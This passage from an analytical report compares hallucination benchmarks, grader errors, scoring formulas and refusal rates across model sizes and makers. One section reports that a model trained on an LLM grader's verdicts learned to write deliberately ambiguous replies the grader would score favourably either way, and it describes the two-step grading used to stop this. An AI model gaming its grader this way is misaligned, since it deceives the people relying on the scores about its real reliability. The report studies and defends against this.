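| Llama 3 8B, correctness rule | 22 | 21 | 13 |

Under the support rule, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations, nearly twice as many as the human annotator did. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 came within a few points of the human rate. Both are strong models, so general ability doesn't guarantee that a grader will apply a loosely worded rule as the researchers intended.

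Llama 3 8B made the opposite error. It missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations when using the correctness rule, so Mistral moved from last to first among the three models. A weak grader can therefore reverse a ranking even when its instructions are sound.

Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether the correctness rule worked better only because its prompt was longer and more structured. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, adding structure to the support rule did not detectably improve it, and shortening the correctness rule did not make it worse. When they removed the extra material from the answers, the share of sound answers that the support rule flagged fell from 53% to 23%, so true elaborations caused much of the problem, but not all of it.

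The human labels follow the correctness rule, so the study measures agreement with that rule and doesn't show which definition is better. The support rule suits a test like PFaithBench, where the model must rely on a supplied text. SimpleQA already instructs its grader to accept extra information that doesn't contradict the reference, so the study's warning applies mainly to graders without that instruction.

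### A trained model that learned to exploit its grader

When developers use a grader's verdicts as rewards in training, the model can learn to produce replies that the grader misjudges. Gao and colleagues saw this when they used a single language model to grade replies as "correct", "incorrect" or "refusal". The model in training began to write ambiguous replies. The grader could accept such a reply as correct if it contained the right answer and treat it as uncertainty if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for an error in both cases.

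An ambiguous reply can score higher on average than a plain answer or a refusal if the grader always gives it the more favorable reading. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the model has a 30% chance of being right. A plain answer earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a refusal is better. An ambiguous reply that counts as correct when it's right and as a refusal when it's wrong earns 0.3 on average. It has the highest average score of the three whenever the model's chance of being right is above 0% and below 100%.

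Gao and colleagues split the grading into two steps. A fixed rule first classes every reply that contains a phrase such as "I don't know" as a refusal, so such a reply can no longer earn the point for a correct answer. A language model then grades the remaining replies as either "true" or "false". Its instructions require "false" for any reply that contradicts itself or doesn't answer the question, so a vague reply that gets past the first step counts as an error.

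HalluLens also checks for refusals first, but it uses a language model to do so, and a model trained against that check might still find wordings that could pass as either a refusal or an answer. A fixed rule like KARL's is harder to exploit but cruder. In one of KARL's examples, models had to say what type of database "Library Literature and Information Science" is. A model trained with a different method replied that it "indexes and abstracts articles" in that field but that it didn't know the specific type, and the rule counted this as a refusal. KARL's own model described it as "often a bibliographic or index database" and got full credit, although the two replies contain much the same information.

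Phrase matching also works only if models refuse in predictable words. KARL's prompt makes the rule workable by telling them to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. On a test without that instruction, the search would miss the reply about Juan Guzmán, which would then count as a wrong answer.

### What misread refusals do to the rate per attempt

When a grader mistakes refusals for wrong answers, it distorts the error rates of cautious models far more than those of bold ones, because cautious models refuse many questions and attempt few. Suppose two models each face 10,000 questions and get 40% of their attempts wrong. The cautious model refuses 80% of the questions and the bold one refuses 5%. If the grader marks 3% of refusals as wrong answers, the cautious model's measured error rate on attempts rises to about 46%, while the bold model's stays at about 40%.

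| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Real refusals | 8,000 | 500 |
| Real attempts | 2,000 | 9,500 |
| Real wrong answers | 800 | 3,800 |
| Refusals misread as wrong answers | 240 | 15 |
| Measured hallucination rate per attempt | 1,040 / 2,240 = 46.4% | 3,815 / 9,515 = 40.1% |
| Hallucination rate per missed question, real → measured | 9.1% → 11.8% | 88.4% → 88.7% |
| F-score, real → measured | 20.0% → 19.6% | 58.5% → 58.4% |

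The two models are equally reliable when they answer, but the cautious one now looks six points worse. In general, if a model refuses a share r of the questions, its real rate per attempt is h, and the grader misreads a share m of refusals, the measured rate is too high by

(1 − h) × mr / (1 − r + mr).

For the cautious model, the distortion stays below one point only if the grader misreads fewer than about one in 240 refusals as wrong answers. These mistakes barely change the F-score and don't change accuracy, because neither a refusal nor a wrong answer counts as correct.

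A grader can also make the opposite mistake and read some wrong answers as refusals. If these make up 3% of each model's attempts, both measured rates fall to 38.1%. Both models then look better than they are, but the comparison between them stays fair.

These distortions are large enough to matter for published results. On HalluLens, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the questions and was wrong on 48.4% of those it attempted, while GPT-4o refused 4.1% and was wrong on 45.2% of its attempts. Suppose the grader misread 3.33% of each model's refusals as wrong answers, in line with its 96.67% accuracy, and made no other mistakes. Llama's real error rate would then be about 38%, below GPT-4o's, which would still be about 45%. If the grader had instead misread 3.33% of each model's attempts as refusals, and all of those misread attempts were wrong answers, Llama's real error rate would be about 50%.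 A tester could narrow that range by having people check a sample of refusals and attempts from each model, since a single accuracy figure for all models can hide an error that mainly affects the most cautious ones.

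## How the benchmarks differ and how the formula changes the ranking

Two benchmarks could rank the same models differently even with a perfect grader, because they use different questions, prompt wording and scoring formulas. The last column of the table gives the result of a model that refuses every question, which is a quick way to see what a formula rewards.

| Test | Source of questions | Should the model know the answer? | Does the prompt invite refusal? | Grades | Main figure | Always refusing |
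|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | People, who kept questions that an OpenAI model got wrong | Not assumed | No | Correct, wrong, refused | F-score | 0, the worst score |
| PreciseWikiQA (HalluLens) | Llama 3.1 70B, from Wikipedia | Yes, always | No | Refused, correct, wrong, unverifiable | Three separate rates | 100% false refusals, 0% accuracy |
| NonExistentRefusal (HalluLens) | Invented names | No, never | No | Treats the thing as real, or doesn't | False acceptance rate | 0%, the best score |
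| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5, from authoritative sources | Not assumed | Yes | Correct, partly correct, wrong, refused | Net score, penalty 1 | 0, fourth of 36 at launch |
| Open rubric | SimpleQA | Not assumed | Yes, with the scoring stated (except at t = 0) | Correct, wrong, refused | Average score at each threshold t | t with credit for refusals, 0 with penalties |
| AbstentionBench | 20 datasets | Only for the answerable questions | No, except in one experiment | Refused or not, correct or not | Recall of refusal | 100%, the best score |
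| PFaithBench | Passages with and without the key fact | It is in the text half the time | Yes | Correct, wrong, refused | Over-answering and over-refusing | 0% and 100%, with no pair right |
| RAG test with gaps | SimpleQA Verified, plus documents | It is in the documents, apart from 18 gaps | Yes, for two of three products | Correct, wrong, refused | Net score, penalty 4 | 0 |

SimpleQA Verified uses the same grades and F-score as SimpleQA. The main metric in FACTS Parametric is accuracy, so a model that always refuses scores zero there too.

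### What the prompt changes

The prompt can change some of these scores substantially. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA instead of giving it the usual prompt, its hallucination rate per missed question rose from 25% to 98% and its net score fell from −5 to −55. Its F-score barely changed, falling from 23.4% to 22.0%.

A refusal rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates come from a prompt that asks models to admit ignorance, so they aren't comparable to rates from SimpleQA results, even when both are calculated with the same formula.

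Small changes in how a prompt offers refusal can affect a model's behavior more than the stated penalty does. Moon cites a study by Zong and colleagues in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction sharply reduced how often Llama 3 8B attempted an answer, and one by Ling and colleagues in which adding an "Unknown" option increased refusals on true-or-false questions. Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain changed behavior more than the size of the penalty did.

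Zong and colleagues also found that models respond far more to a reward for refusing than to a penalty for errors. A model may therefore refuse more often under one version of an open rubric than under the other, even though the two are mathematically equivalent. Kalai and colleagues used the version with credit for refusals and report that a small check with penalties gave similar results. The two findings may differ because Kalai and colleagues' four models were much stronger than Llama 3 8B, but a small check is weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

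The best prompt depends on the purpose of the test. For example, do Rosario and colleagues kept their penalty out of the prompt because they wanted to measure each product's default refusal behavior.

### What the ideal refusal rate changes

The ideal refusal rate is 0% on PreciseWikiQA, 100% on NonExistentRefusal, and 50% on PFaithBench, where half the passages lack the key fact. On SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, the ideal rate differs by model, and nobody knows it exactly. The GPT-5-mini results allow a rough estimate for SimpleQA. If the model can get about 22% of the questions right when it has to guess, a version with perfect judgment would answer those and refuse the other 78%. The real model refused 63%, so by SimpleQA's standard it refused too little. By PreciseWikiQA's standard, every one of those refusals would be a failure, so a developer following that standard would try to lower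 the refusal rate rather than raise it.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience therefore can't label individual refusals as right or wrong. They can only penalize wrong answers relative to refusals, and their formulas differ in the size of that penalty.

### Four models under every formula

The PreciseWikiQA results in *HalluLens* allow a direct comparison of the formulas, since the replies and grades stay the same throughout. The benchmark reports the refusal rate, the hallucination rate per attempt and the accuracy. For Llama 3.1 405B these are 56.77%, 26.84% and 31.62%. The steps, per 100 questions, are:

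1. Attempts: 100 − 56.77 = 43.23.
2. Wrong answers: 43.23 × 0.2684 = 11.60.
3. Check: 43.23 − 11.60 = 31.63 correct answers, which matches the published 31.62 apart from rounding.
4. Hallucination rate per missed question: 11.60 / (11.60 + 56.77) = 17.0%.
5. F-score: 2 × 31.62 / (100 + 43.23) = 44.2%.
6. Net score: 31.62 − 11.60 = 20.0 with a penalty of 1, and 31.62 − 4 × 11.60 = −14.8 with a penalty of 4.

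The check in step 3 works for all 13 models in the benchmark. It also resolves a discrepancy in GPT-4o's hallucination rate, which is 45.15% in the results table and 44.81% in the text. GPT-4o's other two figures imply 45.1%, so the table is right.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy), % | 8.7 | 31.6 | 12.7 | 52.6 | 0 |
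| Wrong, % | 8.2 | 11.6 | 73.4 | 43.3 | 0 |
| Refused, % | 83.1 | 56.8 | 13.9 | 4.1 | 100 |
| Hallucination rate per attempt, % | 48.4 | 26.8 | 85.2 | 45.2 | undefined |
| Hallucination rate per missed question, % | 9.0 | 17.0 | 84.1 | 91.3 | 0 |
| F-score, % | 14.9 | 44.2 | 13.7 | 53.7 | 0 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | −60.7 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Net score, penalty 4 | −24.0 | −14.8 | −280.9 | −120.6 | 0 |

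GPT-4o has the highest accuracy and F-score. The 405B model has the highest net score and the fewest errors per attempt, and the 8B model has the fewest errors per missed question. The developer of any of these models except Qwen2.5 7B could therefore claim first place by choosing a particular standard measure from the literature. With a penalty of 4, refusing every question scores higher than all four models.

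The oddest result is that GPT-4o has a worse rate per missed question than Qwen2.5 7B, even though it gave four times as many correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Any user should prefer GPT-4o. The other measures in the table can't produce this reversal, because none of them gets worse when a model replaces wrong answers or refusals with correct answers. The rate per missed question can get worse as a model learns more, so it shouldn't decide which model is better.

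### Which penalty favors which model

With a net score, the winner depends on the penalty k. GPT-4o gave about 21 more correct answers than the 405B model and 32 more wrong ones, so the two tie when k is 21/32, or 0.66. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these ranges:

| Penalty per wrong answer | Best of the four models | Better than refusing everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.66 | GPT-4o | Yes |
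| 0.66 to 2.7 | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes |
| 2.7 to 6.7 | Llama 3.1 405B | No |
| Above 6.7 | Llama 3.1 8B | No |

AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 puts GPT-4o second. The half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a later version would put it first, with 31 points against 26 for the 405B model. The 8B model is not the best option at any penalty, because whenever it outscores the 405B model, refusing every question scores higher than both. The 8B model's net score of 0.6 is within sampling error of zero.

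These calculations treat the replies as fixed. HalluLens didn't tell the models about any penalty, and a model told that an error would lose it 4 points might refuse more. The results show which of these sets of replies scores highest at a given penalty, but they don't measure how well a model could adapt to that penalty.

The rank correlation between two measures is 1 if they put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across all 13 models in HalluLens, it is 0.95 between accuracy and the F-score, so the F-score adds little to accuracy as a way of ranking these models. It is 0.98 between the net score (with a penalty of 1) and the hallucination rate per attempt. But it is only 0.57 between accuracy and the net score, and accuracy is unrelated to the hallucination rate per missed question (−0.09). A model that refused every question would have placed fifth on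 net score. With only 13 models, a single unusual one, such as Llama 3.1 8B, can shift these figures a lot.

Weighted averages of two rates are just as sensitive. According to VentureBeat, version 4 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gave AA-Omniscience's accuracy and hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each, and version 5 gives them 10% and 5%. If both versions convert the hallucination rate by subtracting it from one, the replies in the table above would earn Llama 3.1 8B 6.2 index points and GPT-4o 3.8 under the old weights. Under the new ones, GPT-4o would lead by 5.7 to 5.4. A model that refused every question would have earned 6.25 points under the old weights, more than either of them.

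The problem is milder on SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash seventh and eighth, with nearly equal F-scores. With a penalty of 1, their net scores would be +3 and −41, and Claude Opus 4 would move up to fourth. The top three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3, would stay in the same order. All three answered at least 94% of the questions, and models that rarely refuse keep much the same order under all of these formulas except the rate per missed question.

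The definition of a refusal can also change a ranking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they shouldn't carry out. In 17.8% of the runs that called for holding back, the agent took no critical action but also said nothing to the user. The main score counts these runs as failures because a silent agent gives the user nothing to act on. Giving them half credit hardly changed the order of the 17 models (the rank correlation with the original was 0.96), but full credit lowered the correlation to 0.81 and raised the score of Kimi K2.5, which was often silent, by 24 points. The paper reports all three versions, so readers who disagree with the strict rule can use another.

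### One score or three shares

Wei and colleagues argue that a single number "can be of great utility, even if it is imperfect". Choosing which version of a model to release, or which of two training methods to keep, requires ranking them. The shares of correct answers, refusals and wrong answers often don't produce a ranking on their own. GPT-4o gives more correct answers than Llama 3.1 405B but also more wrong ones, so choosing between them means deciding, at least implicitly, how bad a wrong answer is.

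Incentives are also a reason to name a main figure. If a benchmark's designers don't name one, readers tend to pick their own, usually accuracy. This happened with SimpleQA. According to Kalai and colleagues, accuracy is often its headline figure, despite its designers' intentions. Given a table of shares with no ranking, readers would probably also rank models by accuracy, and models that guess would again come out ahead.

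Models that behave very differently can get the same score. A net score of 0 can belong to a model that is right half the time, which could be useful to someone who checks every answer, or to a model that never answers, which is useful to nobody. A single score also fixes the penalty for wrong answers, which should depend on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's own guidance, which ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies a penalty above zero, but it is consistent with both 0.5 and 9.

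Benchmarks can avoid choosing a formula by publishing the shares of correct, wrong and refused replies. The three shares add up to 100%, so readers can calculate every measure in the table above from any two of them. The shares also show when the size of the penalty for wrong answers doesn't affect which model ranks higher. The 13 HalluLens models form 78 pairs. In 46 of these, one model gave both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so any sensible scoring rule would rank that model higher. In the other 32, the winner depends on the penalty. These include all 12 pairs that include Llama 3.1 8B.

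The shares also show losses that a single rate would hide. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 3B on trivia questions, using a consistency check much like that of Kalai and colleagues. The share of attempts that were right rose from 58% to 90%. But the model had stopped answering most questions, so correct answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 40.5% to 1.7%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the net score dropped slightly, from 15 to 13.

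Wei and colleagues report the shares of correct, wrong and refused answers, and readers can calculate these shares from the tables in *HalluLens* and *SimpleQA Verified* as shown above. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience leaderboard, accuracy minus the net score gives the share of wrong answers, but the share that is neither correct nor wrong combines refusals with partly correct answers.

Even with all three shares, a reader can't tell how a model would behave with a different prompt, and any grading mistakes remain. A test with unanswerable questions needs separate shares for answerable and unanswerable questions. Altinisik and colleagues also split refusals on answerable questions by whether the original model had answered correctly, which requires results for each question rather than totals.

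A benchmark should publish both a single score, which is most useful for ranking, and the shares of correct answers, refusals and hallucinations, which are more useful for everything else. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, similarly copies the Intelligence Index total but keeps the separate category scores to compare models' strengths. For ranking, a net score with a stated penalty is the best of the available formulas because it has a fixed break-even confidence, unlike the F-score, and never penalizes a correct answer. The designers could also state the penalty at which two leading models change places. For the HalluLens models, a reader would then know to choose GPT-4o if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than two thirds of the credit for a correct one, Llama 3.1 405B if it is between two thirds and 2.7 times that credit, and none of them if it is higher.

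## What the rates show about model size and family

Whether larger models hallucinate less also depends on how the hallucination rate is calculated. *HalluLens* reports that larger models in a family tend to refuse less than smaller ones and to have lower hallucination rates. Its results support the claim about hallucination if the rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. But larger models mostly have higher rates in the same results if wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions not answered correctly, including refusals, as on AA-Omniscience.

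### Six steps up in size

Five of the model families in HalluLens come in more than one size, which gives six comparisons between a smaller model and the next larger one. The table shows the rates for each comparison in percent, and its last row compares two Llama models of equal size. The right-hand column is calculated from the other three. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so Claude 3 Sonnet counts as larger only because Anthropic sells it as the more capable model.

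| Step | Accuracy | Refused | Errors per attempt | Errors per missed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 8.7 → 30.1 | 83.1 → 52.0 | 48.4 → 37.3 | 9.0 → 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B → 405B | 30.1 → 31.6 | 52.0 → 56.8 | 37.3 → 26.8 | 25.6 → 17.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9B → 27B | 18.5 → 25.6 | 22.9 → 19.2 | 76.0 → 68.3 | 71.9 → 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 14B | 12.7 → 18.4 | 13.9 → 15.9 | 85.2 → 78.1 | 84.1 → 80.5 |
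| Mistral 7B → Nemo | 17.3 → 24.2 | 7.8 → 1.1 | 81.2 → 75.5 | 90.6 → 98.6 |
| Claude 3, Haiku → Sonnet | 17.7 → 19.0 | 63.6 → 56.7 | 51.3 → 56.2 | 22.7 → 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → Llama 3.3 70B | 30.1 → 39.8 | 52.0 → 20.0 | 37.3 → 50.2 | 25.6 → 66.7 |

Accuracy rose at all six steps up in size. Errors per attempt fell at five and rose only from Claude 3 Haiku to Sonnet. Refusals fell at four, but rose from Llama 3.1 70B to 405B and from Qwen2.5 7B to 14B. These exceptions are larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they aren't just noise. But with only six steps, refusals would fall at four or more about a third of the time even if size made no difference, and errors per attempt would fall at five or more about one time in nine.

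Errors per missed question rose at four of the six steps. This rate can rise even as a model's answers become more reliable. Mistral Nemo got 7 more questions right per 100 than Mistral 7B and the same number wrong, because it answered nearly all the questions that the smaller model would have declined. A larger share of its answers were correct, but it almost never declined the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

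If a larger model gets more questions right, it will refuse less often even if it declines the same share of the questions it doesn't get right. Llama 3.1 8B declined 91% of those questions. At that rate, the 70B model would have refused 64% of the whole test, but it refused 52%. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for about 19 points of the 31-point drop from the 8B model, and a weaker tendency to decline accounts for about 12. The split is approximate because a model that declines a question it could have answered also lowers its accuracy.

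Refusal rates can differ widely between models of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 32 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's, a slightly larger gap than the one between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which differ almost ninefold in parameters. By the same calculation, higher accuracy explains only about 7 of those 32 points. The newer model attempted 32 more questions per 100 but answered only 10 more correctly, so 50% of its attempts were wrong, up from 37%. Since the two models have the same parameter count, the most likely cause is the later training that shapes how a chat model replies. Meta had also used that stage to teach Llama 3 to refuse some factual questions.

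The exceptions are partly different in HalluLens's long-answer task. Llama 3.1's refusal rate fell with each increase in model size, from 23% to 13% to 9%, and no family had a higher refusal rate at its larger size. *HalluLens* also reports that larger models in a family have higher precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. This was true of Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen, but precision fell by about 1 point from Mistral 7B to Nemo and by 8 points from Claude 3 Haiku to Sonnet.

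The Claude exception doesn't appear on SimpleQA, where Sonnet was wrong on a slightly smaller share of the questions it attempted than Haiku. How refusals change with model size also differs by family. Claude 3 Opus, the top model of its generation, declined far fewer questions than Sonnet or Haiku, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both declined almost none.

### Parameter counts on AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues made a wider comparison in 2025, using open-weight models because their parameter counts are public. Accuracy rose clearly with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two Nvidia models, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, had higher net scores than models of similar or larger size. Jackson and colleagues conclude that architecture or training can improve reliability without more parameters.

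Small models can raise their net scores a lot by declining questions they would otherwise get wrong. The net score is 100 × (A − h(1 − A)), where A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate per missed question, both as fractions. A model with 10% accuracy can score anywhere from −80, if it guesses at everything, to +10, if it declines everything it would get wrong. Lowering its hallucination rate by 10 points adds 9 points to its net score, but only 3.5 points for a model with 65% accuracy. Differences in net score among small models therefore mostly reflect how often they decline.

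Some very small models have among the lowest hallucination rates. When MiniCPM5-1B led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 1%, the next two models were G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%, which, judging by their names, have about 3 billion and 39 billion parameters. At the end of September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, one of the strongest models then available, had a rate of 15%. Google doesn't publish its size, but it almost certainly has far more than 3 billion parameters. Since both very small and very large models can have low rates, a simple effect of size can't explain the pattern.

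### Rates by maker in late 2026

Models from different makers performed very differently in the autumn of 2026. The table gives results on AA-Omniscience v1.1 as percentages of all questions, except in the last column. The Gemini and Opus rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the GPT-6.2 Astra rate comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, the Opus accuracy and the Fable hallucination rate are calculated from the published scores.

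| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate per missed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | about 17 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 66 or more | about 20 or fewer | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | about 69 |

(GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't have been much below the 66% that Opus 5.5 reached at a lower effort setting. Both Claude results include some answers from substitute models.)

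The two Gemini models declined or only partly answered about nine in ten of the questions they missed, while the other models did so for half or fewer. Part of this gap comes from the formula, since the rate per missed question rises as a model learns more. But Opus 5.5 also gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon and about 7 more correct ones per 100 questions, a difference that doesn't depend on the formula.

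Models from the same maker can also differ. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was about 19 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs a quarter as much per token, had a rate of 55%. Each of these two rates has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference could be chance. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%. The rise to 59% doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more wrong answers, because a gain of about 6 points in accuracy could produce the same rise by itself.

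A maker's rate can change quickly from one model to the next. These results, in percent, are for the original AA-Omniscience questions. They come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the firm's other reports and its earlier leaderboard. Several are derived from the firm's net scores.

| Maker | Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate per missed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56 | 40 | about 90 |
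| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | about 49 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | 8 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | 38 | 92 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63 | 19 | 51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 62 | 20 | 54 |

From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by 18 per 100 questions and correct answers by only 1, because Google's newer model declined many questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. Wrong answers fell further with Gemini 4 Argon, but correct answers also fell by another 5 per 100.

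Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar fall at OpenAI, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose 4 points. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token, so it may be a larger model. But GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and had nearly the same rate as Astra. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to have needed a larger model, although price is only a rough guide to size because it also reflects efficiency and profit margins.

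xAI's rate also fell. Grok 4 had 64% at the benchmark's launch in 2025, while two versions of Grok 4.20 had 22% and 17% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in 2026. A ranking of makers by hallucination rate in late 2025 would have put Google's newest model near the bottom, and a year later its successors were at the top.

These rates are only comparable on the same questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. The grader was the same in both tests. Removing questions that a model answers correctly can't change its rate, because the formula ignores correct answers. Corrections to faulty questions could explain part of Argon's fall, because the model makes so few other errors. Google may also have changed the model, which was still rolling out to selected users.

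### Effort settings

Effort settings such as "high" and "max" don't mean the same amount of reasoning at every company, so comparing models at their top settings doesn't compare them at equal effort. In the September 2026 Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra at "max" produced an average of 27,000 tokens per task, compared with 62,000 for Gemini 4 Argon at "high". These averages cover many kinds of task, so they don't show how much either model reasoned about factual questions.

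Accuracy barely changes between the highest reasoning settings. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right at max and 67% at xhigh on Artificial Analysis' version 1.1, and GPT-5.5 got 57% right at xhigh and 56% at high on the original questions. Calderon and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning and found that some reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. More reasoning apparently adds little beyond a certain point.

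The hallucination rate can change more. At max, Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which implies an accuracy of about 65%. At xhigh its accuracy was 66%, but its net score was not among the three highest, so it was at most 46. The model must therefore have answered at least 20 of every 100 questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 59% or more. Even with the most favorable rounding of the published figures, the rate would be about 55%. The extra effort at max seems to have replaced some wrong answers with refusals or partly correct answers, without adding correct ones.

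This result comes from one model, and reasoning may have the opposite effect elsewhere. In AbstentionBench and PFaithBench, reasoning mostly made open models answer more questions that they should have refused. Those tests compared models with and without reasoning on questions that lacked necessary information, whereas the two Opus settings differ only in the amount of reasoning and were tested on questions that have answers.

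### Knowledge, willingness and knowing one's limits

One explanation for these patterns is that larger models store more knowledge, while later training sets how often a model answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge. This fits the rise in accuracy with each step up in model size in HalluLens, and Calderon and colleagues' finding that the largest Gemma 3 model had stored five times as many Wikipedia facts as the smallest. It also explains why two Llama models of the same size refuse at such different rates, and why Google and OpenAI could cut their hallucination rates by about 40 points while accuracy moved by 4 points or less. The most direct evidence is PFaithBench's training experiment, in which the same 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse nearly everything or nothing depending on the mix of training examples.

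In a 2025 OpenAI blog post, Kalai and colleagues argue that a model doesn't have to be large to avoid hallucinating, and that small models may have an advantage. If someone asks a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

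Small models can decline selectively. On HalluLens, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 52% of its attempts, while Mistral 7B, which attempted nearly every question, was right in only 19%. Unless Llama could answer far more questions correctly than Mistral, which is of similar size, it must have declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

The Māori example is an easy case for a small model, though, because a missing language is easy to notice. On most benchmark questions, a small model knows something about the person or subject but not the detail asked for. It then has the same problem as the larger model in the example, and has it more often. Llama 3.1 8B attempted only a sixth of the questions, presumably those it was surest of, and still got nearly half of its answers wrong. The 405B model attempted two and a half times as many and got about a quarter of its answers wrong. On SimpleQA,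 the larger OpenAI models were also better calibrated than the smaller ones.

A model can also be well calibrated without knowing which questions it can answer. Suppose a model can answer 10% of the questions and states 10% confidence for every one of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it declines whenever it is less than 50% sure, it declines the whole test and gets a hallucination rate of zero. The very low rates of some tiny models could come from this kind of blanket caution as easily as from recognizing which questions they can answer. Their accuracy on the questions they attempt would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that chooses its questions well should be right much more often on those than when it has to answer everything.

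Recognizing a gap in knowledge doesn't guarantee a refusal either. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, such as a made-up law of physics, and then answer one another's questions. Some models declined to answer, even though the prompt asked for a letter from A to D. For the half of the questions that came straight from the questioning model, the refusal rate depended mostly on which model was answering and hardly at all on which model had written the question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B were among those that refused consistently.

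For the other half, the questioning model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about its invented concept and based the question on that paragraph, which the answering model didn't see. Refusals almost disappeared, except from Claude 3 Opus, and even its answering rate rose from 44% to 87%. The concepts were still invented, so refusals depended on how a question was written as well as on the model's knowledge.

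Zhou and colleagues also showed models the paragraphs and asked whether the concepts were real. The models identified the invented concepts much more often in this test than when the multiple-choice questions had a fifth option saying the concept didn't exist. The tests aren't equally hard, because a paragraph gives more clues than a question. But the result suggests that a model can have enough information to flag a question as doubtful and still answer it, as one would expect if training sets how readily a model answers separately from what it has learned.

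The evidence favors the view that size mainly adds knowledge, while training mainly determines how readily a model answers instead of refusing. OpenAI's argument shows that a small model doesn't have to hallucinate, but the comparisons here don't support the stronger claim that small models can more easily recognize what they don't know.

### What these comparisons can't separate

Models of different sizes in the same family usually differ in other ways too, which may include training time, training data and the examples used to train refusals. The makers of the best closed models don't disclose enough about size or training to separate their effects.

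The Tülu 3 models in AbstentionBench come closer to a controlled comparison, since both sizes went through the same training stages. The larger one was better at refusing unanswerable questions, which is evidence that size matters as well as training. DeclineCraft found no such advantage for larger open models in general, but those models came from different developers and were trained differently. Neither test measures refusals of ordinary factual questions, which a larger model should refuse less often because it knows more.

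Even the same training method can affect two model sizes differently. If a developer follows Meta's method for Llama 3 and trains each size to refuse the questions it consistently gets wrong, the small model gets more examples of refusing because it makes more mistakes. It might then learn to refuse more often in general, and a comparison would show this as a higher refusal rate for small models. Size would contribute to that difference only through the training examples, and a different method could remove it.

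Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge when models can decline to answer. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored higher when instructed to guess. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of HalluLens's questions, so its 8.7% accuracy may understate what it knows by much more than the 405B model's 31.6% does. Some of the apparent growth in knowledge with size could therefore come from larger models being more willing to answer.

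A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on the same text and then give them all the same refusal examples. A second set of models would get examples chosen from each model's own mistakes. Testing every model with an ordinary prompt and again with an instruction to guess would show how many questions it can answer correctly and which ones it declines when not told to guess.

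## Comparing methods across models that refuse at different rates

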